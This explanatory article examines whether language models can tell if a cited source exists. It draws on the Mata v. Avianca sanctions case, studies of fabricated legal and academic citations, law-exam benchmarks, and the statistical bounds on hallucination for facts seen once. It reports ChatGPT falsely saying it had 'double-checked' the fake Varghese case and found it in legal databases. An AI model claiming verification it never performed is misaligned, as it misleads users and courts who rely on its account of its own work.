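# Can language models tell whether a cited source exists?

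## What it means to check that a cited source exists

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They sometimes produce a fabricated citation, which is a correctly formatted reference to a court case or publication that does not exist. Checking for one means answering an existence question, that is, whether the named source is real. Some people put that question to a language model, occasionally the same one that supplied the citation.

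The best-known example comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in the federal court in Manhattan. The airline argued that Roberto Mata had sued too late, and one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to find decisions that would answer the argument. Their filing of 1 March 2023 cited, among other decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly decided in 2019 by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The airline's lawyers could not find it. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) reports that the Eleventh Circuit's clerk said the decision was not the court's and had no record of any party called Varghese since electronic filing began there in 2010. Castel fined two of Mata's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

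Schwartz had asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that *Varghese* "is a real case", according to court papers quoted by Lat (2023) in *Judicial Notice (05.27.23)*. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, reproduced another reply, in which ChatGPT apologized for earlier confusion and then said that "upon double-checking" the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial legal databases. Schwartz also asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT said they were real too.

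Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked the chatbot about *Varghese*. His May affidavit implied that its answers had reassured him before he submitted something to the court. In a June declaration, he wrote that he had asked after the court's order of 4 May, when he already suspected that the case was invented. Castel treated the change as evidence of bad faith. Schwartz had also searched for the full text of the case himself and found nothing, which was better evidence of whether it existed than anything the chatbot produced.

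### What a model keeps of its training text

Willison objected to the phrase "double-checking" because ChatGPT had no way to double-check anything. The reason is how a language model stores text. During training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every point, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers used in the calculation, to make the token that actually followed slightly more probable. After a great many such adjustments, training ends and only the weights remain, without the documents or a list of them.

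A model can reproduce some passages word for word and cite famous cases correctly, but it does so by computing likely text, and the same computation runs when the source is imaginary. A database search for *Varghese* returns no result, whereas a model working from its weights has no equivalent of an empty result, because any prompt yields probabilities for a next token. Willison guessed that people commonly answer "yes, I double-checked" when asked whether they are sure, and that ChatGPT's reply followed that pattern. The weights may still carry some trace of whether a name occurred in the training text. Experiments can test how strong that trace is and whether the model's answer reflects it.

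The process also helps to explain why *Varghese* looked convincing. Volume 925 of the series it cites does contain decisions from 2019, and two of the three judges on the fake opinion do sit on the Eleventh Circuit. (The third sits on the Fifth.)

In the June declaration, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* reprinted, Schwartz wrote that he had taken ChatGPT for a "highly sophisticated search engine". He was actually using it closed-book, meaning that it answered from what it had learned in training, with no search and no documents. Many assistants can now search. The model writes a query, the surrounding software sends it to a search engine or database, and the text that comes back goes into the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a connector of this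 sort between several popular assistants and CourtListener, a free case-law database that the non-profit Free Law Project runs. Search can reveal that a case is missing, because the query finds nothing. Tools that search can still hallucinate, however. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put the hallucination rate of legal research tools with retrieval at 17% to 33%.

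A reader can't tell from the wording of an answer which of these happened. When Willison asked ChatGPT 3.5 to summarize *Varghese* in May 2023, it sometimes gave him a realistic fake and sometimes apologized that it "couldn't find any information" about the case. The apology is much better, but it still describes a search that never took place. A link that opens the actual decision is more useful than either answer.

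### The parts of a citation

The fake *Varghese* opinion cited other cases, one of them as *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 F.3d 1237, 1254 (11th Cir. 2008). That citation has all the usual parts of an American case citation, and Castel checked what they refer to.

| Part | In this citation | Meaning | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case name | *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.* | The parties | A real Supreme Court decision of 1996, at 516 U.S. 217 |
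| Reporter citation | 516 F.3d 1237 | Volume 516 of the Federal Reporter, third series; the case starts on page 1237 | The third page of another case, *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, which starts on page 1235 |
| Pinpoint page | 1254 | The page with the passage in question | No page of *Zicherman*, which is not in this volume |
| Court | 11th Cir. | Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit | Right for *Miccosukee*, wrong for *Zicherman* |
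| Year | 2008 | Year of decision | Right for *Miccosukee*, wrong for *Zicherman* |

A reporter is a published series of court decisions, and a reporter citation tells readers where to find a decision in it. Lawyers also call the pinpoint page a pincite. Decisions outside the printed reporters often have a database number instead, such as "2019 WL" (for Westlaw) followed by digits. Nothing in the *Zicherman* citation looks wrong. Its volume number, 516, is even correct for both of the real cases, which appear in different reporters.

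An academic reference has authors, a title, a venue (the journal or conference), a year and usually page numbers. It may also have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that the publisher registers for one publication and that links to its web page. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reproduces a fabricated reference from a paper at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language technology. The reference attributes "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback" to Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black, and places it on pages 1 to 15 of volume 10 of *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, for 2022. The journal did publish volume 10 in 2022, but the article does not exist. The reference has no DOI, but its title links to a paper about a language model called Canine.

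An identifier therefore helps only if someone checks that it leads to the source the reference describes. Another example in the same paper, a reference credited to "Y. Zhang and Others", has a preprint number ending in 12345. The number is real, but it belongs to a paper by a different author.

### Four questions about a citation

A citation can fail in several ways, and the text of the fake *Varghese* opinion happens to illustrate them all.

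- Does the source exist? *Varghese* does not.
- Do the parts of the citation belong together? Those of *Zicherman* come from two different cases, which makes it a mismatched citation.
- Is the quotation in the source? The opinion quotes *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a real Supreme Court decision, on the purpose of the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability at issue in Mata's suit. The words are not in the decision, which dates from January 1999, four months before the Convention.
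- Does the source support the claim? The opinion cites *In re Rimstat* for a point about bankruptcy. That case is real and concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct under Rule 11, the rule that Castel went on to apply to Mata's lawyers.

The subject here is whether a source exists and whether the parts of its citation belong together. A good index of names and locations can settle both questions, but someone has to open the source to check a quotation or a claim. Hicks makes the same distinction. CourtListener's lookup service, which matches citations against more than 18 million in its database, catches a case that does not exist, but a real case that does not support the point calls for "a careful read". In *Who Checks the Citations*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sort the errors in real court filings into five types. Four of them correspond to the questions above. The fifth is the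 incorrect pincite, which gives the right case but the wrong page, and checking it also requires the text.

Telling a fabricated citation from a mismatched one takes some care. *Varghese* supposedly starts on page 1339 of volume 925, but that page falls inside a real decision, *J.D. v. Azar*, so someone who looked up only the reporter citation would find real case law. Texas State Law Library's *I can't find a case I looked up* recommends searching for the case name alone, then the reporter citation alone, and then checking whether the details match. It also warns that typing errors are common in legal writing. A single wrong digit can cause a mismatch even when no language model was involved.

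Researchers differ on which faulty citations count as non-existent. Liu and colleagues, who measured how often ChatGPT models invent citations, counted mismatches as inventions. One of their examples is "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" at 995 F.2d 348, which is really the location of *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Sakai and colleagues were more lenient. If they found a similar paper, they classed the reference as non-existent only when at least two key attributes, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers, matched no reliable source. The two studies' figures therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

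### How many filings and papers

By early 2026, Liu and colleagues had identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations through their own research and public datasets. The longest-running public count they used is *AI Hallucination Cases*, by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

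These are counts of cases, and one case may contain many bad citations. The entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated decisions, one false quotation and seven misrepresented decisions. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found, or implied, that a party relied on invented material, so the database leaves out fabrications that neither the opponent nor the judge noticed.

New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth quarter by late November. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools were largely responsible. In May, Liu and colleagues had described the problem as growing and "not yet self-correcting". The later numbers are evidence against that, though the last quarter is incomplete and the count still depends on what courts notice.

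Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, including their workshops. They found 295 papers with at least one non-existent reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of papers had at least one. The true number is probably higher, because they checked by hand only references that mentioned certain venues and whose titles had no close match in the databases. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers across four large repositories and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated.

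### Measuring a checker

Two numbers describe how well a person, program or model separates fabricated citations from real ones. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of fabricated citations that the checker flags. The false alarm rate is the share of real citations that it wrongly flags. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, 4 of them fabricated, and a checker flags 3 of the 4 along with 9 of the 36 real ones. Its detection rate is 75% and its false alarm rate is 25%, but 9 of its 12 flags are on real citations.

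A checker that flags every source as fake has a detection rate of 100%, and one that passes every source, as ChatGPT did with Schwartz's cases, never raises a false alarm. A model's answer bias, its tendency to say "real" or "fake" regardless of the source, can therefore be mistaken for skill when only one of these rates is measured.

False alarms matter a lot in practice because most citations are real. Sakai and colleagues extracted 741,656 references from the papers they studied. Even a 1% false alarm rate would flag more than 7,000 real references in a collection that size. Their automatic screening compared titles with databases and picked out 2,950 papers for inspection. One in ten of those papers contained a fabricated reference.

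A checker may also abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that it cannot tell. This is often the right response for a closed-book model and an obscure citation, and it leaves the citation to someone who can look it up. Abstentions complicate scoring because a detection rate can include or exclude them. If a checker flags two of four fabricated citations, passes one and abstains on one, its detection rate is 50% of all the fabricated citations but 67% of those on which it gave a verdict. Anyone comparing two published detection rates needs to know whether each one includes abstentions.

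## Exam questions compared with facts that rarely appear in text

Language models get high marks on law exams, but those marks are weak evidence that a model can tell whether a cited case exists. Law exams consist largely of standardized questions on material that textbooks and websites repeat many times, whereas an ordinary court decision may appear in only a few documents, or in one.

### Exam scores since 2023

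When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports the model's results on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many states use. Half of the points come from the 200 multiple-choice questions of the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), and the rest come from six essays and two practical writing tasks. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68.0% for the average student, 49.2% for an earlier ChatGPT model and 25% for guessing. Its total score was about 297 out of 400, above the 266 that New York requires.

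OpenAI also said that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found little support for this beyond a percentile chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they tend to score lower. GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile against a July sitting and about the 62nd against first-time candidates. It was slightly below the middle of the candidates who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but had doubts about the grading of the essays. Even with the published grades, GPT-4 reached only the 15th percentile of successful candidates on the written half, compared with the 69th on multiple choice.

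Models' multiple-choice scores have risen since then. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 MBE questions, or roughly 88% to 94% correct. Descrybe sells a competing legal product, which it says answered all 200 correctly, so it had no incentive to overstate their scores. Human scores have changed much less. The examiners' organization, NCBE (2026), put the national mean for July 2026 at 140.7 on the MBE's 200-point scale, about 1.7 points lower than the year before. GPT-4 scored 158 on the same scale.

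Professors at the University of Maryland's law school have given their own final exams to OpenAI's models and graded the answers on the same curve as their students' work. GPT-4-turbo's grades ranged from B+ to D. Three semesters later, in spring 2025, the newer o3 earned three A+s, according to Blair-Stanek, Gifford and colleagues (2025) in *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)*. GPT-5.5's grades on the spring 2026 exams ranged from A+ to B+. Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026) saw no noticeable improvement on o3 in *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, though they warn that the sample is small. The leaderboard for Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a set of legal reasoning tasks, is also consistent with a plateau. In October 2026 Claude Fable 5 led it with 88.56%, only a point and a half above Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025.

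Results from other countries are more mixed, especially on long written answers. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four of the Indian multiple-choice exams in the study, but on written papers all five graders gave the human answers a higher total. Five models reached the admission threshold for Taiwan's bar exam in *TW-LegalBench* (2026). *GPBam* (2026) tested 32 models on complete legal opinions in German public law, without search. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, while the median model scored 30.2. A claim that "AI passes the bar" may therefore be true of only the best two or three models, and not of the cheaper ones that many people use.

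### How repetition helps

The hearsay rule generally stops a court from accepting an out-of-court statement as proof of what it asserts. Textbooks explain the rule, students post summaries of it, and thousands of judicial opinions restate it before applying it. During training, each of these passages shifts the model's weights in a similar direction, despite differences in wording. After enough of them, many different prompts will lead the model to the same rule.

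The citation for an ordinary case is repeated in training text far less often than a typical exam fact. The case's name and reporter citation appear together in copies of the opinion and in later documents that cite it. If there are only a few of these, training makes only a few small adjustments to the model for that pairing. The training text also contains an enormous number of other citations with the same layout but different names and numbers, so the model learns the layout extremely well and the individual citations unevenly.

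Kandpal and colleagues measured this effect in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023). For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from about 25% on questions with around 10 relevant documents to more than 55% on those with around 10,000, or roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. Questions about famous subjects could simply be easier, so the researchers also trained a smaller model with and without some of the relevant documents. Removing the documents lowered accuracy on the corresponding questions, which is good evidence that repetition caused at least part of the rise.

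Most researchers can't search the training text of a commercial model, so they estimate how often a subject appears there from its prominence, meaning how often people cite or discuss it. For *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a test of about 14,000 questions, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Accuracy rose with popularity. Larger models did much better than small ones on popular subjects, but only slightly better on the least popular ones.

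The bar exam covers well-documented material. Martínez points out that its content is very general and does not follow the law of any single state. He also argues that GPT-4 effectively takes the test "open-book", since so much of the relevant text was in its training data. Human candidates study the same rules but cannot use notes during the exam.

### Whether exam success is only repetition

Models may answer some test questions by repeating what they have read. This can happen through contamination, where the questions, or close copies of them, are in the training text. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) cites the example of GSM1k, a privately written counterpart to a popular public arithmetic test. Several families of models did up to 13% worse on the private version.

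Katz and colleagues had OpenAI check their bar exam questions against GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI found no match. That result relies on OpenAI's own analysis, and the check could not rule out that the training data contained other questions on the same points of law. A test written after training ended is a better safeguard.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight language models on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The LSAT's organizers publish one past test a year. The April 2025 test appeared after the training cutoff (the date at which a model's training text ends) of all eight models. Ku compared the models' accuracy on the 77 questions in that test with their accuracy on 1,037 questions from ten other published tests.

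| Model | April 2025 test | Ten other tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 53.2% | 63.2% |

The larger models did not do clearly worse on the new paper, as they should have if they had been reciting memorized answers. A gap of one or two points means little when each question is worth 1.3 points. Shuffling the answer options made no meaningful difference, so the models had not just memorized which letter was correct for each question. These models write out their working before they answer. When Ku switched this off in the two models that allow it, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points, mostly on logical reasoning questions.

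The LSAT requires no legal training, so Ku's experiment is evidence about how models reason rather than what they remember of the law. Mathematics provides stronger evidence about reasoning. In 2026 models proved theorems that nobody had proved before, so their training text cannot have contained the proofs.

The Maryland exams required both knowledge and reasoning, and o3's worst grade there, in administrative law, shows a limit of reasoning. For forty years, under a decision called *Chevron*, courts had generally deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, after o3's training text ended. The model could apply the rules it had learned, but it could not have worked out by reasoning that the Court had overruled one of them.

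### What reasoning can't supply

An exam question might describe a farmer who agrees over the phone to sell a field and then changes his mind. The candidate has to say whether the buyer can enforce the deal. A contract for the sale of land must usually be in writing, but there are a few exceptions, and the facts in the question show whether one applies. A candidate who knows these rules can answer even if the facts are entirely new.

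Multiple choice also helps because the correct answer is one of the options shown. Katz and colleagues looked at how GPT-4 ranked the four options. On contracts questions, its first choice was right 88% of the time, and the right answer was among its top two choices almost 97% of the time. Even when the model picked the wrong option, it had usually ruled out some of the others.

*Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, is the invented case from the *Mata* filing. Someone with legal knowledge could tell that the citation is plausible, because airlines get sued, the Eleventh Circuit hears such appeals, and volume 925 has decisions from 2019. But they couldn't work out from legal rules which case begins on page 1339. That depends on which appeals the courts happened to decide that spring, which decisions the publisher put into the volume, and how many pages the earlier ones filled.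 To know which case it is, they would need to have read the volume or something that cites it.

A model can still use reasoning to detect an impossible citation, such as one that places a 2019 decision in a volume printed in 1990, or one to a decision that supposedly discusses a law passed years later. These checks are worth making, and a strong model may be good at them. They are less useful against citations that a model invented, since those tend to follow the usual pattern.

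An exam candidate also gets credit for a sound argument that names no cases, but a citation checker's only task is to determine whether a cited case exists.

### Famous cases and obscure ones

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, measured how well language models recall facts about individual American court cases. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of three levels of the federal courts: the district courts, where trials take place, the courts of appeals above them, and the Supreme Court. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 factual questions about each case, such as which court decided it, who wrote the opinion, whether the court affirmed or reversed, and whether the case was real. They collected more than 800,000 answers.

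On questions whose answers could be checked against records, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. This version of GPT-4 was slightly later than the one that passed the bar exam. Some of the questions were hard, and a lawyer without a library would fail many of them too. Still, GPT-4's two results show that passing the bar exam implies little about knowledge of particular cases.

All four models did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on the courts of appeals and worst on the district courts. A likely reason is that cases from higher courts are more prominent, but part of the difference comes from the questions. The researchers gave the models each case's citation when asking which court had decided it. Only Supreme Court cases are cited to the *U.S. Reports*, whereas a citation to the series for district courts could refer to any of 94 courts. A model that remembers nothing about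 the cases will therefore still do better on those from the Supreme Court.

Comparing Supreme Court cases with each other avoids that problem. Dahl and colleagues ranked them by PageRank, which scores a case highly if many cases cite it, especially heavily cited ones. The models made fewer errors on more prominent cases. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, errors dropped much faster above around the 90th percentile, so the improvement was concentrated in the most prominent tenth of the Court's decisions. Llama 2 showed no such change.

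The models made the most errors on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest decisions and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was Chief Justice. New decisions have had little time to gather citations and commentary, and the newest may be more recent than the training text.

Prominence explains only part of the models' performance. Among the courts of appeals, the models did well on the circuits that cover New York and California, as one might expect, but they did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers often consider the most influential. Dahl and colleagues had no explanation for this. Citation counts are also only a stand-in for how often a case appears in training text, which nobody outside the companies can count for models like GPT-4.

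When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, models named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favored Joseph Story, an influential nineteenth-century justice, and PaLM 2 favored John McLean. One would expect this from a system that has learned how often names occur in general but retained little about the case in question.

The main difficulty in checking a citation is that a model may not be able to distinguish an obscure real case from a fabricated one. A fabricated case appears in no training document, and an obscure one may appear in only two or three, too few for the model to retain much. Failure to recognize a name is fairly strong evidence against a supposed landmark, because the model would recognize a real one, but very weak evidence against an unremarkable district court ruling. A checker that treats unfamiliar names as fake will therefore have high detection and false alarm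 rates, with most false alarms falling on minor cases. For facts that occur exactly once in the training data, there is a mathematical lower bound on how often a model must be wrong.

### Citations in drafted documents

The models in that study are now old, and newer ones have memorized more. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive ChatGPT models, from a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 from November 2025, 92 legal drafting prompts that left the choice of cases to the model. All eight had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so they are the models that people without lawyers were most likely to use. The prompts asked for the kinds of documents in which courts had found invented cases. The researchers then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw.

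Around 25% of the GPT-3.5 models' citations were fabricated. In well under a year, the share fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. It rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be due to chance in sampling. These figures include mismatched citations, so the share of wholly invented ones is probably somewhat lower.

The newer models also put more citations into each document. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain 1.3 bad ones on average. At GPT-4o's best rate, only about one in four such briefs would contain any. A reader of one clean brief from either model learns almost nothing about which rate applies.

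Liu and colleagues also counted how often other cases had cited the ones that the models chose. For GPT-3.5 the median was over 500, so it mostly chose landmark cases, and it still fabricated a quarter of its citations. GPT-4o chose much less famous cases, with a median as low as 105, the lowest of the models tested, but it also had the lowest fabrication rate. A better model can evidently cite less famous cases and make fewer mistakes, so at least part of the later rise in fabrication at GPT-5.1 must have a cause other than obscurity, which the experiment does not identify.

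Even 105 citations is a lot for a court decision, and many real decisions have few or none. A model drafting a brief can pick cases it has learned well, but a model checking a brief has to assess whatever cases it contains, including a district court ruling that nobody else has cited. A model that rarely fabricates citations when drafting may therefore still be unable to verify someone else's citations from memory.

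### Why statutes are easier

Legislation is easier for a model to remember because the number of provisions is limited, and lawyers and judges cite the important ones often. The Thai statute collection that Akarajaradwong and colleagues assembled has 106,041 sections, including old and repealed law, whereas CourtListener has millions of case citations.

In their benchmark, NitiBench+, a model is given the facts of a real Thai case and must produce a verdict, the reasoning behind it and the sections that apply. In November 2026 they published results for 33 models on 500 held-out cases that they do not release, in three settings, one of them closed-book. They checked every cited section against their collection and counted it as invented if the law did not exist or had no such section. They excluded citations they could not check this way, such as those to some ministerial regulations.

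The best models almost never invented a section. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory, and all of them exist. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra each invented 0.2%. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni invented 53.0% of the sections it cited, and OpenThaiGPT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained further on Thai text, invented 23.8%. Extra training on legal text reduced the rate for GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal to 11.1%, from 14.9% for the general model it is based on.

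The leading models' results are impressive, and they show that language models can cite sources in at least some subjects without inventing a noticeable share of them. The results are less reassuring about case law, because statute sections are numbered in sequence, which makes them easier to guess. Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code has a section 1435, on the age of marriage, and nearly every lower number is also a section. A model that knows the name of the Code and guesses a number will usually cite a real section. The errors fit this explanation. Of 19,815 invented citations across all the models, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and only 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

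Citing the right section is much harder than citing an existing one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections each model cited with those the court had relied on. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses the court's sections or adds others. The large providers' commercial models scored between 0.26 and 0.60 from memory, and between 0.86 and 0.92 when the researchers put the court's sections in the prompt. F1 can slightly understate a model's accuracy, because an extra section may still be relevant law. Even so, a model can avoid inventing provisions without remembering which one governs a case.

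A model is much less likely to guess a case citation correctly than an exam answer. A made-up volume and page number may well point to a page inside a real decision, as those of *Varghese* do, but the chance that the decision starts on that page and has the right name is negligible.

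## The statistical argument about facts seen only once

Some real court decisions never appear in a model's training text. Counting the decisions that appear exactly once gives a good estimate of how often the missing ones come up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses that estimate to prove that certain models produce falsehoods at some minimum rate. In 2025, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues linked this rate to the problem of telling true statements from false ones, which has the same form as asking whether a cited source exists.

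Both results concern base models, which come out of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use post-training to turn the base model into an assistant that can answer questions or decline to answer them.

### Estimating what the training text left out

Suppose a tiny corpus contains ten mentions of court cases. Case A appears four times, case B three times, and cases C, D and E once each. If a new document mentions a case, how likely is it that the case is not in the corpus?

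We can estimate this by removing one of the ten mentions at random and treating it as the new one. If it is a mention of case A, three others remain, so the case is already familiar. If it is the only mention of C, D or E, no others remain, so the case would have been new. Three of the ten mentions are of cases that appear only once, so the estimate is 30%.

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which originated with Alan Turing and which I. J. Good published in 1953. It equals the number of singletons (facts that appear exactly once) divided by the total number of mentions, and it estimates what statisticians call the missing mass. Strictly speaking, removing one of ten mentions gives the answer for a corpus of nine, but the difference is negligible in a large corpus. An estimate from ten mentions is very rough. With a million independent mentions, there is at least a 99% chance that the estimate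 is within about 0.7 percentage points of the true value, even if some cases are mentioned far more often than others.

The estimate is 30% because it divides the three singletons by the ten mentions in the corpus. It is easy to divide by the five cases instead, which gives 60%, the share of cases that are singletons.

### Why a calibrated model produces falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala study what they call factoids, which are plausible, arbitrary pieces of information that may be true or false. "Arbitrary" means that the training text doesn't help determine whether an unseen factoid is true. Their example is a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. An inequality such as 572 < 120523 is not arbitrary, because anyone who has learned the rules of arithmetic can check it. A court case's reporter citation is much closer to the sandwich example than to the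 inequality.

Kalai and Vempala's other main concept is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. They apply the same idea to whole factoids generated by a language model. The model is calibrated if the factoids it generates with the same probability, say one in a million each, also have that probability on average in real text, and if this holds at every level of probability. This is a weak requirement, because a forecaster can meet it by giving the yearly average chance of rain every day.

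In the ten-mention example, about 30% of future mentions will be of unseen cases, so about 30% of a calibrated model's output must name cases it has not seen. The model cannot distinguish real unseen names from invented ones, and the possible invented names far outnumber the real ones, so nearly all of that 30% will be fabricated. A model that only repeated cases A to E would fabricate nothing, but it would be miscalibrated by about 30 percentage points.

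Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7 ÷ √n

The number of training documents is n. The third term is tiny when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and the last is tiny when the training set is large. The proof assumes that the training text is entirely true, so the hallucinations do not come from errors in the source material. The bound is close to the best possible. A program that memorizes every fact it sees, and otherwise picks unseen factoids at random, can be almost perfectly calibrated while hallucinating at a rate no higher than the singleton share.

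### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from a classification task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier must label plausible texts as valid or as errors. Half of the test texts come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. If the texts are citations, the classifier must tell whether each source exists, and half of the sources are invented.

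Any base model can serve as the classifier, and nobody has to ask it anything. It assigns a probability to every text, so one can label texts above some threshold as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

for any base model and any training distribution free of errors. |V| is the number of valid texts.

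| Symbol | Definition | With citations |
|---|---|---|
| V, E | The valid texts and the errors, which together make up all plausible texts | Real citations and invented ones |
| p | The training distribution, which gives errors no probability | How often documents mention each real case |
| p̂ | The base model's own distribution | How likely the model is to write each citation |
| err | p̂(E), the probability that the model generates an error | The share of its citations that are fabricated |
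| err_iiv | The probability that the threshold classifier mislabels a test item | Its error rate on the half-real, half-invented test |
| A | The texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold | The citations that the classifier labels as real |
| δ | The absolute difference between p̂(A) and p(A) | The gap between A's share of the model's output and its share of real mentions |

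Suppose that invented citations outnumber real ones by a thousand to one, that δ is 0.01, and that the classifier mislabels 10% of the test. Then at least 18.9% of the citations the model generates are fabricated (20% minus 0.1% minus 1%).

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is a missed fabrication, an invented citation that the model writes with a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. Each invented citation makes up 1/|E| of the invented half of the test, so a missed one adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. It adds its full probability to err, which is more than twice as much.

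A real citation below the threshold is a false alarm. Suppose false alarms make up 20% of real mentions, which is 10% of the test. Then 20% of the training distribution lies below the threshold, and so does about 20% of the model's output, within δ. Very little of that output can be real citations. There are only |V| of them, and the model writes each one below the threshold with probability at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be fabricated. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

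The quantity δ is a mild measure of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. If 80% of the training text lay above the threshold but only 70% of the model's output did, slightly raising all the above-threshold probabilities would improve the model's predictions, and training makes this kind of adjustment.

The inequality implies that a calibrated model that classifies badly must also fabricate, but a model that fabricates a lot may still classify well. It might keep repeating a few invented cases that a test made of random errors would rarely include. Fabrications in court filings usually come from language models, so they tend to be citations to which a model assigns high probability, and they should be harder to catch than random errors.

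The threshold classifier also differs from someone typing "Is *Varghese* a real case?" and reading the reply. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the inequality becomes useless. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for questions with C options, exactly one of them right, and no option to abstain:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

Here opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same design could reach with any threshold. With two options, the right-hand side equals opt(G). If no such model can separate right answers from wrong ones better than a coin toss, at least half of the replies will be wrong.

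### A worked example with citations

To recover the singleton bound, Kalai and colleagues treat the training text as N pairs of questions and answers. Each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list of candidates, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N. With at least 99% probability,

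err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

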